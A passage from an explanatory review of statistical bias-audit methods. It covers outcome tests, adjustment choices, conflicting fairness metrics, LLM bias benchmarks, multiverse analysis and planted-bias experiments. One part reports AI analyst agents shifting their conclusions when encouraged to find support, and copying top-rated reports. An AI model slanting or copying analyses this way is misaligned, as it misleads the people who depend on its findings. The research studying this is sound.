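Papers from countries that are not "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) received more citations once accepted, so the outcome test alone would have indicated a higher bar for them. But area chairs accepted them slightly more often than WEIRD papers with the same scores, so the robust test was inconclusive. Papers without an author from a top-25 institution had a lower acceptance rate but also received fewer citations. Ibrahim and colleagues planned 27 outcome comparisons in advance, including measures of novelty and what eventually happened to rejected papers. None gave statistically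 significant evidence of a higher bar for a group that also had a lower acceptance rate.

The acceptance gap for less prestigious institutions was uncertain in these years. When the researchers shuffled the institutional labels at random, a gap that large appeared fairly often (p = 0.27). Among papers submitted for 2026, the gap was larger, at 2.8 points, and chance was a less likely explanation (p = 0.033). It is too early to know how those papers will do.

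#### Departures from the theorem

Ibrahim and colleagues call their design "inspired by" the robust test because it differs from the theorem. They adjusted acceptance rates for reviewer scores, field, year and length, whereas the theorem uses unadjusted rates. They also tested rejected papers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The third difference, probably the most important, is that contraband is exactly what an officer is searching for, while citations are only a rough stand-in for the quality an area chair is trying to judge. Well-known institutions attract attention, so their papers may earn more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere. That could hide a higher standard for less prestigious authors. The researchers adjusted for how widely cited the authors already were, but accept that prestige may still affect the results.

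The findings also rule out less than the researchers suggest. They report the citation gaps in standard deviations and conclude that any higher bar for papers from non-WEIRD countries is at most about 0.06 standard deviations. But with 4,677 papers, a measure with a standard deviation of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.03 or more, and they report 0.008. That fits a percentile scale from 0 to 1, which matches their definition of the citation measure and the table above. On that scale, 0.06 is 6 percentile points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

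Their check of the monotone ratio assumption is not very informative either. They compared the variance of reviewer scores in each group and found almost no difference (a ratio of 1.01 for institutional prestige). But they had already restricted the papers to a narrow band of scores, which forces the two variances to be similar. The assumption concerns how well area chairs can judge quality from everything they see, and scores within a narrow band don't measure that.

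ICLR allows authors to post a paper publicly under their names before the decision, and the most suggestive result concerns the papers posted this way. Their acceptance gap for less prestigious institutions was 3.4 points, compared with 0.2 for the other papers. Authors choose whether to post, so the two sets of papers may differ in other ways. One explanation is that area chairs recognise the authors and treat a famous institution as a sign of quality. If the sign is accurate, this is statistical discrimination with a single threshold, and an outcome test may not detect it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a conference could investigate this by requiring early versions to be anonymous.

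## Why methods disagree

Suppose two auditors study the same court. One reports a large disparity against a group, and the other reports that membership of the group hardly affects outcomes. One of them may have made a mistake, perhaps by relying on extraction software that misses half of the relevant details. But both could be right if their methods have different estimands, which are the exact quantities the methods estimate.

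A larger sample will tend to bring the two results together if chance caused the disagreement, but not if the estimands differ, because more data will then only make each auditor more certain of a different number.

### A large gap that explains very little

Suppose a court grants 27% of all claims. A small group makes up 2% of the claimants, and its grant rate is 14 percentage points lower than everyone else's (13.3% against 27.3%). In 10,000 claims, about 27 of the group's 200 members would win, compared with about 55 if they won at everyone else's rate. Members of the group win about half as often as other claimants, so any comparison of grant rates will show a disparity.

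A predictive model's ranking of features reflects a different quantity, which is how much each feature helps to predict outcomes across all claims. If q is the group's share of claims, d is the gap and p is the overall grant rate, then:

share of variance explained = q(1 − q)d² / p(1 − p)

Here the attribute explains (0.02 × 0.98 × 0.14²) / (0.27 × 0.73), or about 0.2%, of the variance. Splitting the claims by it would also reduce Gini impurity by about 0.2%, so a random forest would probably rank it near the bottom. The split wouldn't improve accuracy, because refusal is the best guess for both members and non-members. Even if the group made up half of the claimants, the same gap would explain only 2.5% of the variance.

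Both results are correct. The gap shows whether the group fares worse, while the ranking shows which features are most useful for predicting rulings. This difference probably explains some of the conflicts in the refugee study, which compared gaps in grant rates with feature importance.

Importance also depends on which other features the model has. If the records include nationality, language and country of birth, the trees can split on any of the three, so each gets only part of the importance it would have had alone. Another common measure shuffles a feature's values and records how much accuracy falls. Shuffling nationality may barely reduce accuracy if the model can still use language, so all three features can look unimportant even when the model relies heavily on the information they share. An auditor can avoid this by shuffling or removing all three together.

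Regression has a related weakness. If two features correlate at 0.95, the variance of each coefficient is about ten times what it would be without the correlation (1 / (1 − 0.95²)), and the margin of error is about three times as wide, so a real effect may fail to reach statistical significance.

### Non-significant results

If an auditor's sample contains only 15 members of the group and two of them win their claims, the 95% interval for the group's grant rate runs from about 4% to 38%. That range includes the 27% grant rate for everyone else, so the difference isn't significant. It also includes 13%, so the sample is no evidence against a 14-point gap. An auditor who reports "no significant disparity" from this sample doesn't contradict one who found a disparity in 10,000 claims.

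To show that any disparity is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran one on nine American and Chinese language models. They scored each model on how far it favours men (positive) or women (negative), and the averages were +0.03 for the American models and +0.02 for the Chinese ones. An ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.84), but with so few models this is weak evidence that the two groups are similar. The equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 0.1 (p = 0.044), but not one of more than 0.08 (p = 0.084). The researchers accept that choosing 0.1 was a judgment call.

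### Which factors to adjust for

Auditors often disagree because they adjust for different things. In this invented example, an employer favours applicants with a high-school diploma.

| | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| With a diploma | 40 of 80 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Without a diploma | 2 of 20 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| All applicants | 42 of 100 (42%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

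The gap is 20 points before adjusting for the diploma and zero after. The numbers in the table can't show which comparison is right, because that depends on whether the job requires what a diploma certifies. If it does, the unadjusted comparison creates an appearance of bias, which is called omitted-variable bias. If the diploma has nothing to do with the job, the adjusted comparison hides the diploma requirement that keeps Black applicants out. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this included-variable bias, a term they take from Ian Ayres.

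In a similar real case, the Duke Power Company began in 1955 to require a diploma for promotion, which severely limited the prospects of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the requirement had little relation to job performance and was therefore unlawful, whatever the company's motive. Adjusting for diplomas would have made the racial disparity in promotions look smaller.

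Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression for decisions with a measurable goal. The analyst uses all the recorded information to estimate how likely each person is to have the outcome that matters, then adjusts for that estimate alone. A diploma would count only as far as it predicted performance. The analyst then checks how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

They applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table shows how the choice of adjustment changes the result.

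| Adjustment | Odds of a frisk, compared with white people |
|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 times as high |
| Nearly every recorded factor | About 1.2 times as high |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About twice as high |

Adjusting for nearly everything shrinks the disparity because officers acted on cues such as "furtive movements", which are correlated with race but predict weapons poorly. Adjusting for risk increases it because the white people stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped). The disparity remained when the researchers allowed for an unrecorded factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

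The two regressions estimate different things. The regression with every factor estimates whether officers treat people differently by race when everything else on the form is the same. The risk-adjusted regression estimates whether equally risky people of different races face different odds of a frisk, for any reason. Jung and colleagues also generated artificial stops in which the frisk decision never used race directly but did use the uninformative cues. On these stops, the regression with every factor correctly found almost no racial difference, while the risk-adjusted one correctly found odds about 1.6 to 1.7 times as high.

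Even the risk-adjusted estimand depends on how much weight the analyst gives to each level of risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but at high risk they frisked Black people more often. The choice of weights therefore determines which group fared worse overall.

#### Who should choose

One side would accept a factor as a control if it is statistically related to the decision's goal. This rule prevents analysts from picking controls to suit a conclusion. It also handles postcodes, which may be a stand-in for race, a source of legitimate information, or both, given residential segregation. Risk adjustment uses only the part of the postcode's information that predicts the outcome.

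However, this requires a measurable goal, which refugee decisions lack. It also assumes that whatever predicts the goal is legitimate. Jung and colleagues include race when they estimate risk, because leaving it out can make the estimates less accurate. As a result, their method may not detect statistical discrimination, such as frisking people because of their race's average risk.

The other side regards legitimacy as a legal and moral question. EU law, for instance, lets an institution justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. If a factor predicts the outcome, that may help to show that using it is appropriate, but the rule could still be unnecessary if a less harmful one would work as well. A court can weigh such arguments openly, and its decision binds the institution. But courts decide case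 by case, often years later, and the institution has a strong incentive to argue that whichever factors shrink the gap are legitimate.

People affected by the decisions could also have a say. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes a study in which laypeople helped choose how to build a predictive model. Their choices generally led to fair and accurate models, and were especially effective at keeping designers from dropping small groups from the data.

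An auditor can report the result with and without each disputed factor, whoever makes the final choice. For the employer above, the auditor would report that the gap is 20 points if the diploma is irrelevant and zero if the job requires it. A court could then rule on the diploma without settling a dispute between statisticians.

### When fairness formulas can't all hold

Some metrics conflict even if everyone agrees on the data and the factors. Equalised odds is the condition that two groups have the same true positive rate (t) and the same false positive rate (f). It therefore includes equal opportunity, which concerns only t. If p is a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, the decision-maker selects this share of the group:

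selection rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If both groups have the same t and f, their selection rates differ by

(t − f) × (p₁ − p₀)

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or t = f. If t = f, the decisions have no relation to the true outcomes.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) illustrate this in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* with a bank that screens mortgage applications, where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay on time. If the bank selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not in each group, it satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, but drawing lots would work just as well. If it instead selected 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not in each group, equalised odds would still hold, but demographic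 parity would fail because the bank would select 33% of the experienced workers and 17% of the young ones.

A similar conflict lies behind the dispute over COMPAS, the American reoffending software. Its designers aimed for predictive parity, which means that people labelled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. Critics objected to its higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 50 of 150 in another. In each group, the software labels 50 people high-risk, and 30 of them reoffend. Predictive parity holds, at 60%, and the software catches 30 of the 50 reoffenders in both groups. But the false positive rate is 40% in the first group (20 of the 50 people who don't reoffend) and 20% in the second (20 of 100). When groups reoffend at different rates, imperfect software can't equalise all three of these measures.

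Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity. That is sensible where true outcomes are known. But nobody knows the base rates in refugee decisions, so an auditor can't tell whether a failure of demographic parity reflects differences in the judges' standards or in the claims.

#### Conflicting metrics in face recognition

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (April 2026), Alsayed tried to measure how often such conflicts arise in practice. The study ran two face-recognition models on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of photographs. These have no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names.

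| Names beginning with | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| G to L | 88% | 6% | 4% |
| M to R | 85% | 8% | 5% |
| S to Z | 83% | 10% | 6% |

Alsayed combined the metrics into a Fairness Disagreement Index. For each pair of metrics, the index averages two differences, one between the groups' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and one between their ranks. Zero means perfect agreement. The index ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and from 0.99 to 1.05 for the other, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

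The table doesn't support that reading, because all three metrics put the groups in the same order, with A to F best and S to Z worst. The index may be high simply because accuracy rises as performance improves, while error rates fall. Alsayed's formula gives 0.91 for the table's raw numbers but only 0.02 after converting accuracy into an error rate.

The table also reports an accuracy that is impossible given the error rates. A group's accuracy must lie between 100% minus one error rate and 100% minus the other. For names from A to F, that range is 95% to 97%, but the table gives 90%. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often fairness metrics conflict.

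A more believable finding is that as the threshold for declaring a match rises, the gap between groups in false positives shrinks and the gap in false negatives grows. Auditors who use different thresholds can therefore disagree about the same software. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) warns that setting a separate threshold for each group makes the software look fairer than it is. The international standard recommends using one threshold for everyone and reporting error rates separately for each group. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the standard doesn't prescribe a single measure of fairness.

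### Do bias measures for language models agree?

Researchers have compared bias measures for language models more often than methods for human decisions, since anyone can run many measures on the same models. Early measures were mostly intrinsic, meaning they tested for stereotyped associations inside a model, such as between "nurse" and "woman". Extrinsic measures test what a model does in a task. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison across hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation between the two kinds. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting results in this field to mismatched metrics. For example, one team measured intrinsic bias by the probability a model assigned to stereotyped sentences, and extrinsic bias by running a stereotype classifier on the model's writing.

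Some measures do agree. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports that its new measure correlates with an established intrinsic test at 0.79 on one model and 0.73 on another. In a 2026 thesis, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, Hosseinpour compared seven models that detect toxic comments and found that several measures of the gap between comments mentioning men and those mentioning women ranked the models similarly. But the strongest matches were between measures calculated from the same models' predictions on the same task, where agreement is most expected.

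#### Three methods under matched conditions

*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on five models. The first, BBQ, is a set of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. The second used a language model to judge answers to loaded questions, and the third compared the sentiment of a model's writing about different groups. All three used the same list of nationalities, and two used prompt sets of similar size.

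The methods ranked the models very differently. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment. On gender, Flan-T5-XL came first with the judge and last on sentiment. With five models and no significance test, some of these differences could be due to chance, but individual answers suggest other causes. In one BBQ question, the narrator invites a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event, then wishes they had invited only the Iranian friend because the other was rude. Asked who was rude, Llama declined to answer, which BBQ counts as an error. Berrayana and colleagues think Llama's caution may be defensible. However, the text identifies the British friend as the rude one, so the question seems to test reading comprehension more than prejudice.

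Later work supports that suspicion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies that release commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often correlated weakly, and benchmarks of similar design sometimes agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject.

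#### Ten audits of ten models

In the most direct comparison so far, published in September 2026, Guey and colleagues applied ten audits of gender bias in occupations to ten leading models. Two audits, including BBQ, hardly distinguished the models because nearly all of them now give neutral answers. The researchers report that the other eight detected bias.

That count is generous. Positive scores favour men or match the stereotype, and negative scores favour women, but the count uses the average size of each model's score regardless of direction. That average will be above zero even if the scores are pure noise. One audit, Discrim-Eval, counts as a detection although its average score was 0.00 when direction was included, and that average changed sign in about half of the resamples. Five audits gave a sizeable and stable result.

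| Audit | Task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person in free text | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Answer survey questions | +0.19 |
| Hiring | Choose between equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

The models tended to follow stereotypes in open-ended tasks but favoured women when they had to choose. The hiring test showed an even stronger preference on social class, with the models choosing the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. An auditor who used only personas and one who used only hiring choices would report opposite biases, and both findings could be correct.

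The researchers used Kendall's W to measure agreement about which model is most biased. W is 1 if all the audits rank the models identically, and random rankings by eight audits give about 0.12 on average. The observed value was 0.07 (p = 0.83).

The audits could disagree because their measurements are unreliable, even if they all measure the same thing. When the researchers split each audit's questions in half, the two halves often ranked the models differently. Reliability was 0.39 for Marked Personas and 0.11 for BiasLab, so the expected correlation between these two would be only √(0.39 × 0.11), or about 0.2, if they measured the same thing. The researchers added six weaker models to widen the differences between models. Reliability rose for several audits (to 0.71 for Marked Personas), but agreement between audits stayed at chance level. The researchers conclude that the audits probably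 measure different things, although they did not run the two most reliable audits, Hiring and WinoBias, on the weaker models.

Whether those two audits agree depends on how "most biased" is defined. Nine models have published scores in both. The two rankings have a correlation of about −0.6 when models are ranked by the size of their bias, but about +0.5 when they are ranked from most male-favouring to most female-favouring. Mistral Large, for instance, has the most stereotyped score on WinoBias (0.83) but a score of zero in hiring. Nine models are too few for either correlation to be significant, but the scores fit a pattern in which some models lean further towards women in every task, which moves them closer to zero on WinoBias and further from it in hiring.

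### Running every defensible analysis

Even with a fixed estimand, an analyst has to decide which records to exclude, how to group ages, which model to fit and so on. A multiverse analysis makes every combination of defensible choices and reports the spread of results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted this method from psychology to algorithmic fairness, using software that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. It works like this:

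1. List the decisions and the reasonable options for each.
2. Run the analysis for every combination of options, called a universe.
3. Record the fairness score in each universe.
4. Find out which decisions change the score most.

Nine decisions about building the software could be combined in 61,440 ways, called universes. Three more decisions concerned only how to evaluate the finished software: whether to compare all racial groups or only the majority with everyone else, whether to count groups left out of training, and which of seven populations to test on. These three decisions allow 28 evaluations of the same model with the same metric, and the researchers found that the resulting fairness scores could differ greatly. A dishonest company could therefore publish only the most flattering score. The researchers call this fairness hacking, and publishing all 28 scores would expose it.

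Human analysts also vary in this way. In a 2018 project, 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

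In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave the referee data and two other datasets to AI agents. They specified the estimand in advance so that an odds ratio and a difference in percentages would not be mistaken for a disagreement. The agents still reached different conclusions. Encouraging agents to search hard for support raised the share that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, compared with telling them it was implausible. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of all analyses, which narrowed this gap but did not close it.

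Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested 150 AI agents on stock-market data. When asked how trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of about 6% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of about 5%. This choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between agents. Reviews by other agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing agents the five top-rated reports reduced it within each type of measure, but mostly because the agents copied those reports, so their agreement was not extra evidence.

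Gao and Xiao had one agent list the possible choices in a published study, another reject the invalid ones, a third run the remaining combinations and a fourth check the code. They applied this to ten published studies in management and economics, at a median cost of $56 each. Across 1,755 analyses, the share that kept both the direction and the significance of the published result ranged from zero for two studies to 78% for one outcome in another study. The share that kept the direction, whether or not the result stayed significant, was usually higher.

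These shares are not probabilities that a finding is true. Each analysis counts once, so including five similar ways to group ages gives that choice more influence. The spread also can't reveal a flaw that every universe shares, such as missing records. If some universes adjust for a disputed factor and others don't, the spread mixes different estimands. For the employer above, it would run from zero to 20 points because the question about diplomas is unsettled, and averaging the results can't settle it. It's better to run a separate multiverse for each answer to that question.

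### What must match before two methods conflict

Two methods conflict only if they give incompatible answers to the same question. To answer the same question, they must cover the same decisions and people, with the same exclusions, define the groups in the same way, and adjust for the same factors. Where software gives scores, they must also use the same threshold. Comparing women with men estimates a different quantity from comparing women with the average. Similarly, in tests of police searches, the gap between groups in how often people are searched is a different quantity from the gap in how often searches succeed.

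Methods can also disagree because they measure the gap on different scales. Suppose one court grants 50% of men's claims and 40% of women's, and another grants 12% and 6%. The gap in percentage points is larger in the first court (10 against 6), but the ratio is larger in the second (2 against 1.25). Two auditors could therefore name different courts as the worse one without either making a mistake.

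Adjusting for a factor can also change an odds ratio even when both groups have the same mix of that factor. Suppose a court grants 80% of men's strong claims and 50% of women's, and 50% of men's weak claims and 20% of women's. Men's odds of success are four times women's for both strong and weak claims. If half of each sex's claims are strong, the overall grant rates are 65% for men and 35% for women, and the odds ratio is only 3.4. The difference in grant rates is 30 percentage points with or without adjusting for strength.

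After matching all this, the auditor still has to compare the two estimates. Suppose one method finds a gap of 8 points and the other a gap of 5, each with a standard error of 3. Only the 8-point gap is significant, but the estimates differ by just 3 points, and the standard error of that difference is 4.2 if their errors are independent. If both methods use the same records, their errors are probably related, so the auditor should bootstrap the difference itself by running both methods on each resampled set of records.

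## Testing methods where the truth is planted or partly known

When two methods really conflict, comparing them more carefully won't show which one is wrong. Researchers need at least some cases with a known answer. They can get part of this ground truth by creating the bias themselves, paying experts to judge a few hundred cases, comparing decision-makers with one another, or finding situations in which chance decided who got which judge or which name.

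### Planting bias in a dataset

A researcher who plants bias starts with data that seem fair, alters them to one group's disadvantage and checks whether a method detects the bias. An early example is *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, by Hinnefeld and colleagues (2018), which examined how well six fairness metrics detected biased sampling and biased labels. It warned that some metrics can miss bias and so falsely reassure people.

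Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, used seven datasets, five of them tables and two of them collections of medical images. They planted bias in three ways:

- **Underrepresentation.** They deleted a share u of the disadvantaged group.
- **Label bias.** They changed a share f of the group's positive labels to negative, choosing the labels at random.
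- **Proxies.** They added a column equal to the protected attribute plus random noise. The less noise, the more the column reveals about a person's group.

They first trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data. The table shows the equal opportunity gap in percentage points for four of the datasets, and how well a person's group can be predicted from the other features, where 50% is no better than guessing.

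| Dataset | Group revealed by other features | Gap, no labels flipped | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes (Adult), by gender | 93% | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 99.8% | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Employment (Folktables), by race | 68% | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 69% | 17 | 21 | 15 |

Deleting people had much less effect. Even removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed the gap by no more than 3 points in any dataset.

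In the COMPAS data, where a positive label means that the defendant did not reoffend, the gap was smaller with every label flipped than with none. The model couldn't easily distinguish Black defendants from others, so it made fewer favourable predictions for everyone. It correctly classified 7% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend, down from 68%, and 22% of the white ones, down from 85%. Another type of model stopped making favourable predictions, and its gap fell from 18 points to zero. An auditor who looked only at the gap would conclude that this model was perfectly fair, even though it was trained on the most biased labels.

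#### Detecting the planted bias

Ceccon and colleagues then tested three detection measures, this time using only the altered data, since an auditor has no clean copy. Each measure rose with the kind of bias it was meant to detect and stayed fairly flat for the other two kinds, with one exception in the COMPAS data.

Two of these tests were almost impossible to fail. The measure of underrepresentation is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share, so it has to rise when researchers delete members of the disadvantaged group. The measure of proxies is how well a model can predict people's group, which will improve if the model is given a column that closely matches the group.

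The measure of label bias, called the separation difference (SD), faced a more serious test. The researchers train a model to predict the labels, then check how reliably it gives people with positive labels higher scores than people with negative ones. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be randomly chosen members of the advantaged group with a positive and a negative label, and let d⁺ and d⁻ be the same for the disadvantaged group. If ">" means "gets a higher score than", the researchers' formula can be rearranged as:

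SD = ½ [Pr(a⁺ > a⁻) + Pr(a⁺ > d⁻) − Pr(d⁺ > a⁻) − Pr(d⁺ > d⁻)]

SD is therefore positive if the model tends to score the advantaged group's positives higher than the disadvantaged group's positives. Suppose women are the disadvantaged group. Flipping labels at random leaves fewer women with positive labels, but those women are no different on average from the ones whose labels were flipped, so this doesn't raise SD directly. SD rises only if the model learns from the flipped labels to give women lower scores, and it can learn this only if other features reveal who is a woman.

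This probably explains why SD barely moved in the COMPAS data, where the other features reveal little about race. SD did rise in the employment data, where the other features reveal about as little about the protected attribute, so weak proxies don't always keep SD from rising. Still, a court with severely biased labels but few proxies for the protected attribute could get an SD that suggests little bias.

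There is also no threshold above which SD indicates bias. Ceccon and colleagues could see SD rise because they had the original dataset for comparison, but an auditor has only one version. Even the original datasets had disparities, such as the income data, where 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000 before anyone flipped a label. The researchers accept that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from accurate data about groups that differ.

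#### Starting with fairer data

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, looked for datasets that already had almost no disparity. They used the results of 649 students on a Portuguese course and about 14,700 students on two online courses. Male students were 2.5 to 5.7 percentage points less likely to pass than female students, and the researchers made another version with no gap by removing the records of some girls who passed. They treated these results as correct and then planted bias against the male students.

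They didn't flip labels at random. They lowered the male students' scores, added some noise and applied the original pass mark:

biased score = original score − β × (half the range of scores) + noise

If marks run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.2, each boy loses two marks. Ignoring the noise, a boy who earned 11 fails a course with a pass mark of 10, but a boy who earned 18 still passes. Subtracting marks is probably closer to how a prejudiced examiner behaves than flipping results at random, which is as likely to fail the best student as a borderline one.

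The researchers also removed students from the data in three ways. They deleted male students at random, deleted mostly the weaker ones ("self-selection"), or deleted male students who had passed and female students who had failed ("malicious selection"). An invented example with 100 boys and 100 girls shows how the last two can mislead an auditor who compares pass rates.

| What happened | Boys recorded as passing | Girls recorded as passing |
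|---|---|---|
| Fair marking, complete records | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Fair marking, but half of the passing boys and half of the failing girls are missing | 25 of 75 (33%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |
| Fair marking, but 30 of the weakest boys never enrolled | 50 of 70 (71%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| The same 30 never enrolled, and examiners wrongly fail 15 boys | 35 of 70 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

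In the second row, missing records create a large disparity although the examiners are fair. In the last row, the examiners are biased, but the boys who enrolled are stronger on average, so the pass rates are equal.

Legast and colleagues trained models on biased data and scored each one twice with the same metrics, once on the original test data and once on a biased version. Biased labels distorted accuracy and equalised odds but not demographic parity, which doesn't use labels. Malicious selection and self-selection distorted all five metrics, though usually less than biased labels distorted the metrics that use labels.

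The distortion could also reverse the ranking of methods for removing bias. In one online course with planted label bias, the two methods that did best when measured against the correct labels seemed to do badly against the biased ones. Several methods that seemed to do well against the biased labels had lost much of their accuracy on the correct ones. Researchers who score detection methods against an archive's own rulings could make the same mistake and choose the method that best reproduces the bias.

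### Estimating bias from a few hundred expert judgements

An organisation may be able to pay experts to examine a small number of cases thoroughly. The obvious way to use their judgements is to compare them with the original decisions on the same cases, but each decision-maker may have handled only a few of those cases, or none. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, proposed a method that needs no overlap. For recruiters who might be biased against women, it works like this:

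1. For each recruiter, train a model on past decisions to predict whom that recruiter would choose.
2. Adjust the model's cut-off, separately for women and men, until the number of people it chooses is a fixed multiple c of the number the recruiter chose. If c is 1, the model chooses as many women and as many men as the recruiter did.
3. Apply the model to the candidates whom the experts have judged, to estimate what the recruiter would have decided about them.
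4. Among the candidates whom the experts consider qualified, calculate the share of women and the share of men that the model chooses. Divide the gap between these shares by c.

The method relies on a model's tendency to reproduce the bias in the decisions it is trained on, a tendency that usually worries computer scientists. Training can also add new bias, which step 2 is meant to remove.

#### A guarantee that rarely applies

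Dong and colleagues prove that the result is exact if the model has the right mathematical form. Their proof assumes that once we know either the recruiter's decision or the model's prediction, whichever of the two we know first, the other gives no further information about whether the candidate is qualified.

The result then follows from counting the qualified candidates whom both the recruiter and the model choose. Recall is the share of the recruiter's choices that the model also makes, and precision is the share of the model's choices that the recruiter also made. Under the two conditions, these shares are the same among qualified candidates as among all candidates, so:

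recall × (qualified people the recruiter chose) = precision × (qualified people the model chose)

The model therefore chooses recall/precision times as many qualified people as the recruiter. This ratio equals c, because it is the number of people the model chooses divided by the number the recruiter chose.

However, the two conditions can hardly ever both hold. Suppose the recruiter hires some people whom the model would reject. The prediction adds no information once we know the recruiter's decision, so these people must be qualified as often as the recruiter's other hires. The decision also adds no information once we know the prediction, so everyone the model would reject must be qualified as often as everyone it would hire. The same must then be true of the people the recruiter hires and rejects. So if the model and the recruiter ever disagree, the proof covers only recruiters whose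 decisions are unrelated to qualifications. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

#### Results on simulated decisions

Dong and colleagues used real data about people from four datasets but simulated both the correct answers and the decisions. In one set of simulations, ten decision-makers each recognised about 95% of the men who deserved a positive decision. The least biased recognised 90% of the women who deserved one, and the most biased recognised 54%. The true gaps between men and women therefore ranged from 5 to 41 percentage points and averaged 23.

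The researchers compared their method with three others. One trains a model on the expert judgements alone and treats its predictions as correct. Another compares selection rates, as the benchmark test does. The third, confident learning, is a general technique for finding wrongly labelled data. The table shows the average error in percentage points when 20% of each group deserved a positive decision.

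| Dataset | New method, 100 expert labels per group | New method, 400 per group | Model of expert labels, 400 per group | Selection rates | Confident learning, 400 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 8.2 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 15.0 | 23.4 |
| Credit card defaults | 12.9 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 24.8 | 22.7 |
| Promotions | 8.2 | 4.6 | 13.5 | 16.2 | 22.9 |
| Hospital readmissions | 8.1 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 24.6 |

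Confident learning was about as accurate as reporting no bias for any of the ten decision-makers, which would be wrong by 23 points on average. It assumes that errors in the labels don't depend on a person's group, which rules out the bias it was supposed to find here.

Someone who guessed 23 points for everyone would be wrong by 10 points on average. With 100 expert labels per group, the new method is only slightly better than that in three datasets and worse in the other. With 400 labels it is clearly more useful, especially when 30% of each group deserved a positive decision, where its errors fell to between 2.9 and 7.3 points. (An auditor wouldn't know that 23 was the right guess, of course.)

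The comparison puts selection rates at a disadvantage because they measure a different quantity. If 20% of each group is qualified and false positives are equally common in both, a 30-point gap in recognising qualified people produces only a 6-point gap in selection rates. Selection rates could rank the ten decision-makers correctly and still show a large error in this table.

In another set of simulations, the decision-makers set a higher bar for women and also ranked them wrongly because they misjudged a factor such as education. With 400 labels per group, the new method's errors were between 3 and 7 points. On the income data, a model trained only on the expert labels did about as well.

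#### Whose judgement counts as correct

These results assume that the expert labels are right. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out that many tasks have no unique gold standard. For example, members of a hiring committee may disagree about who is qualified. Dong and colleagues reply that a panel can still represent an organisation's own goals if it has enough time and expertise. In that case, the method measures how far a recruiter's treatment of men and women departs from the panel's. If the panel undervalues women too, the method will miss some of the recruiter's bias.

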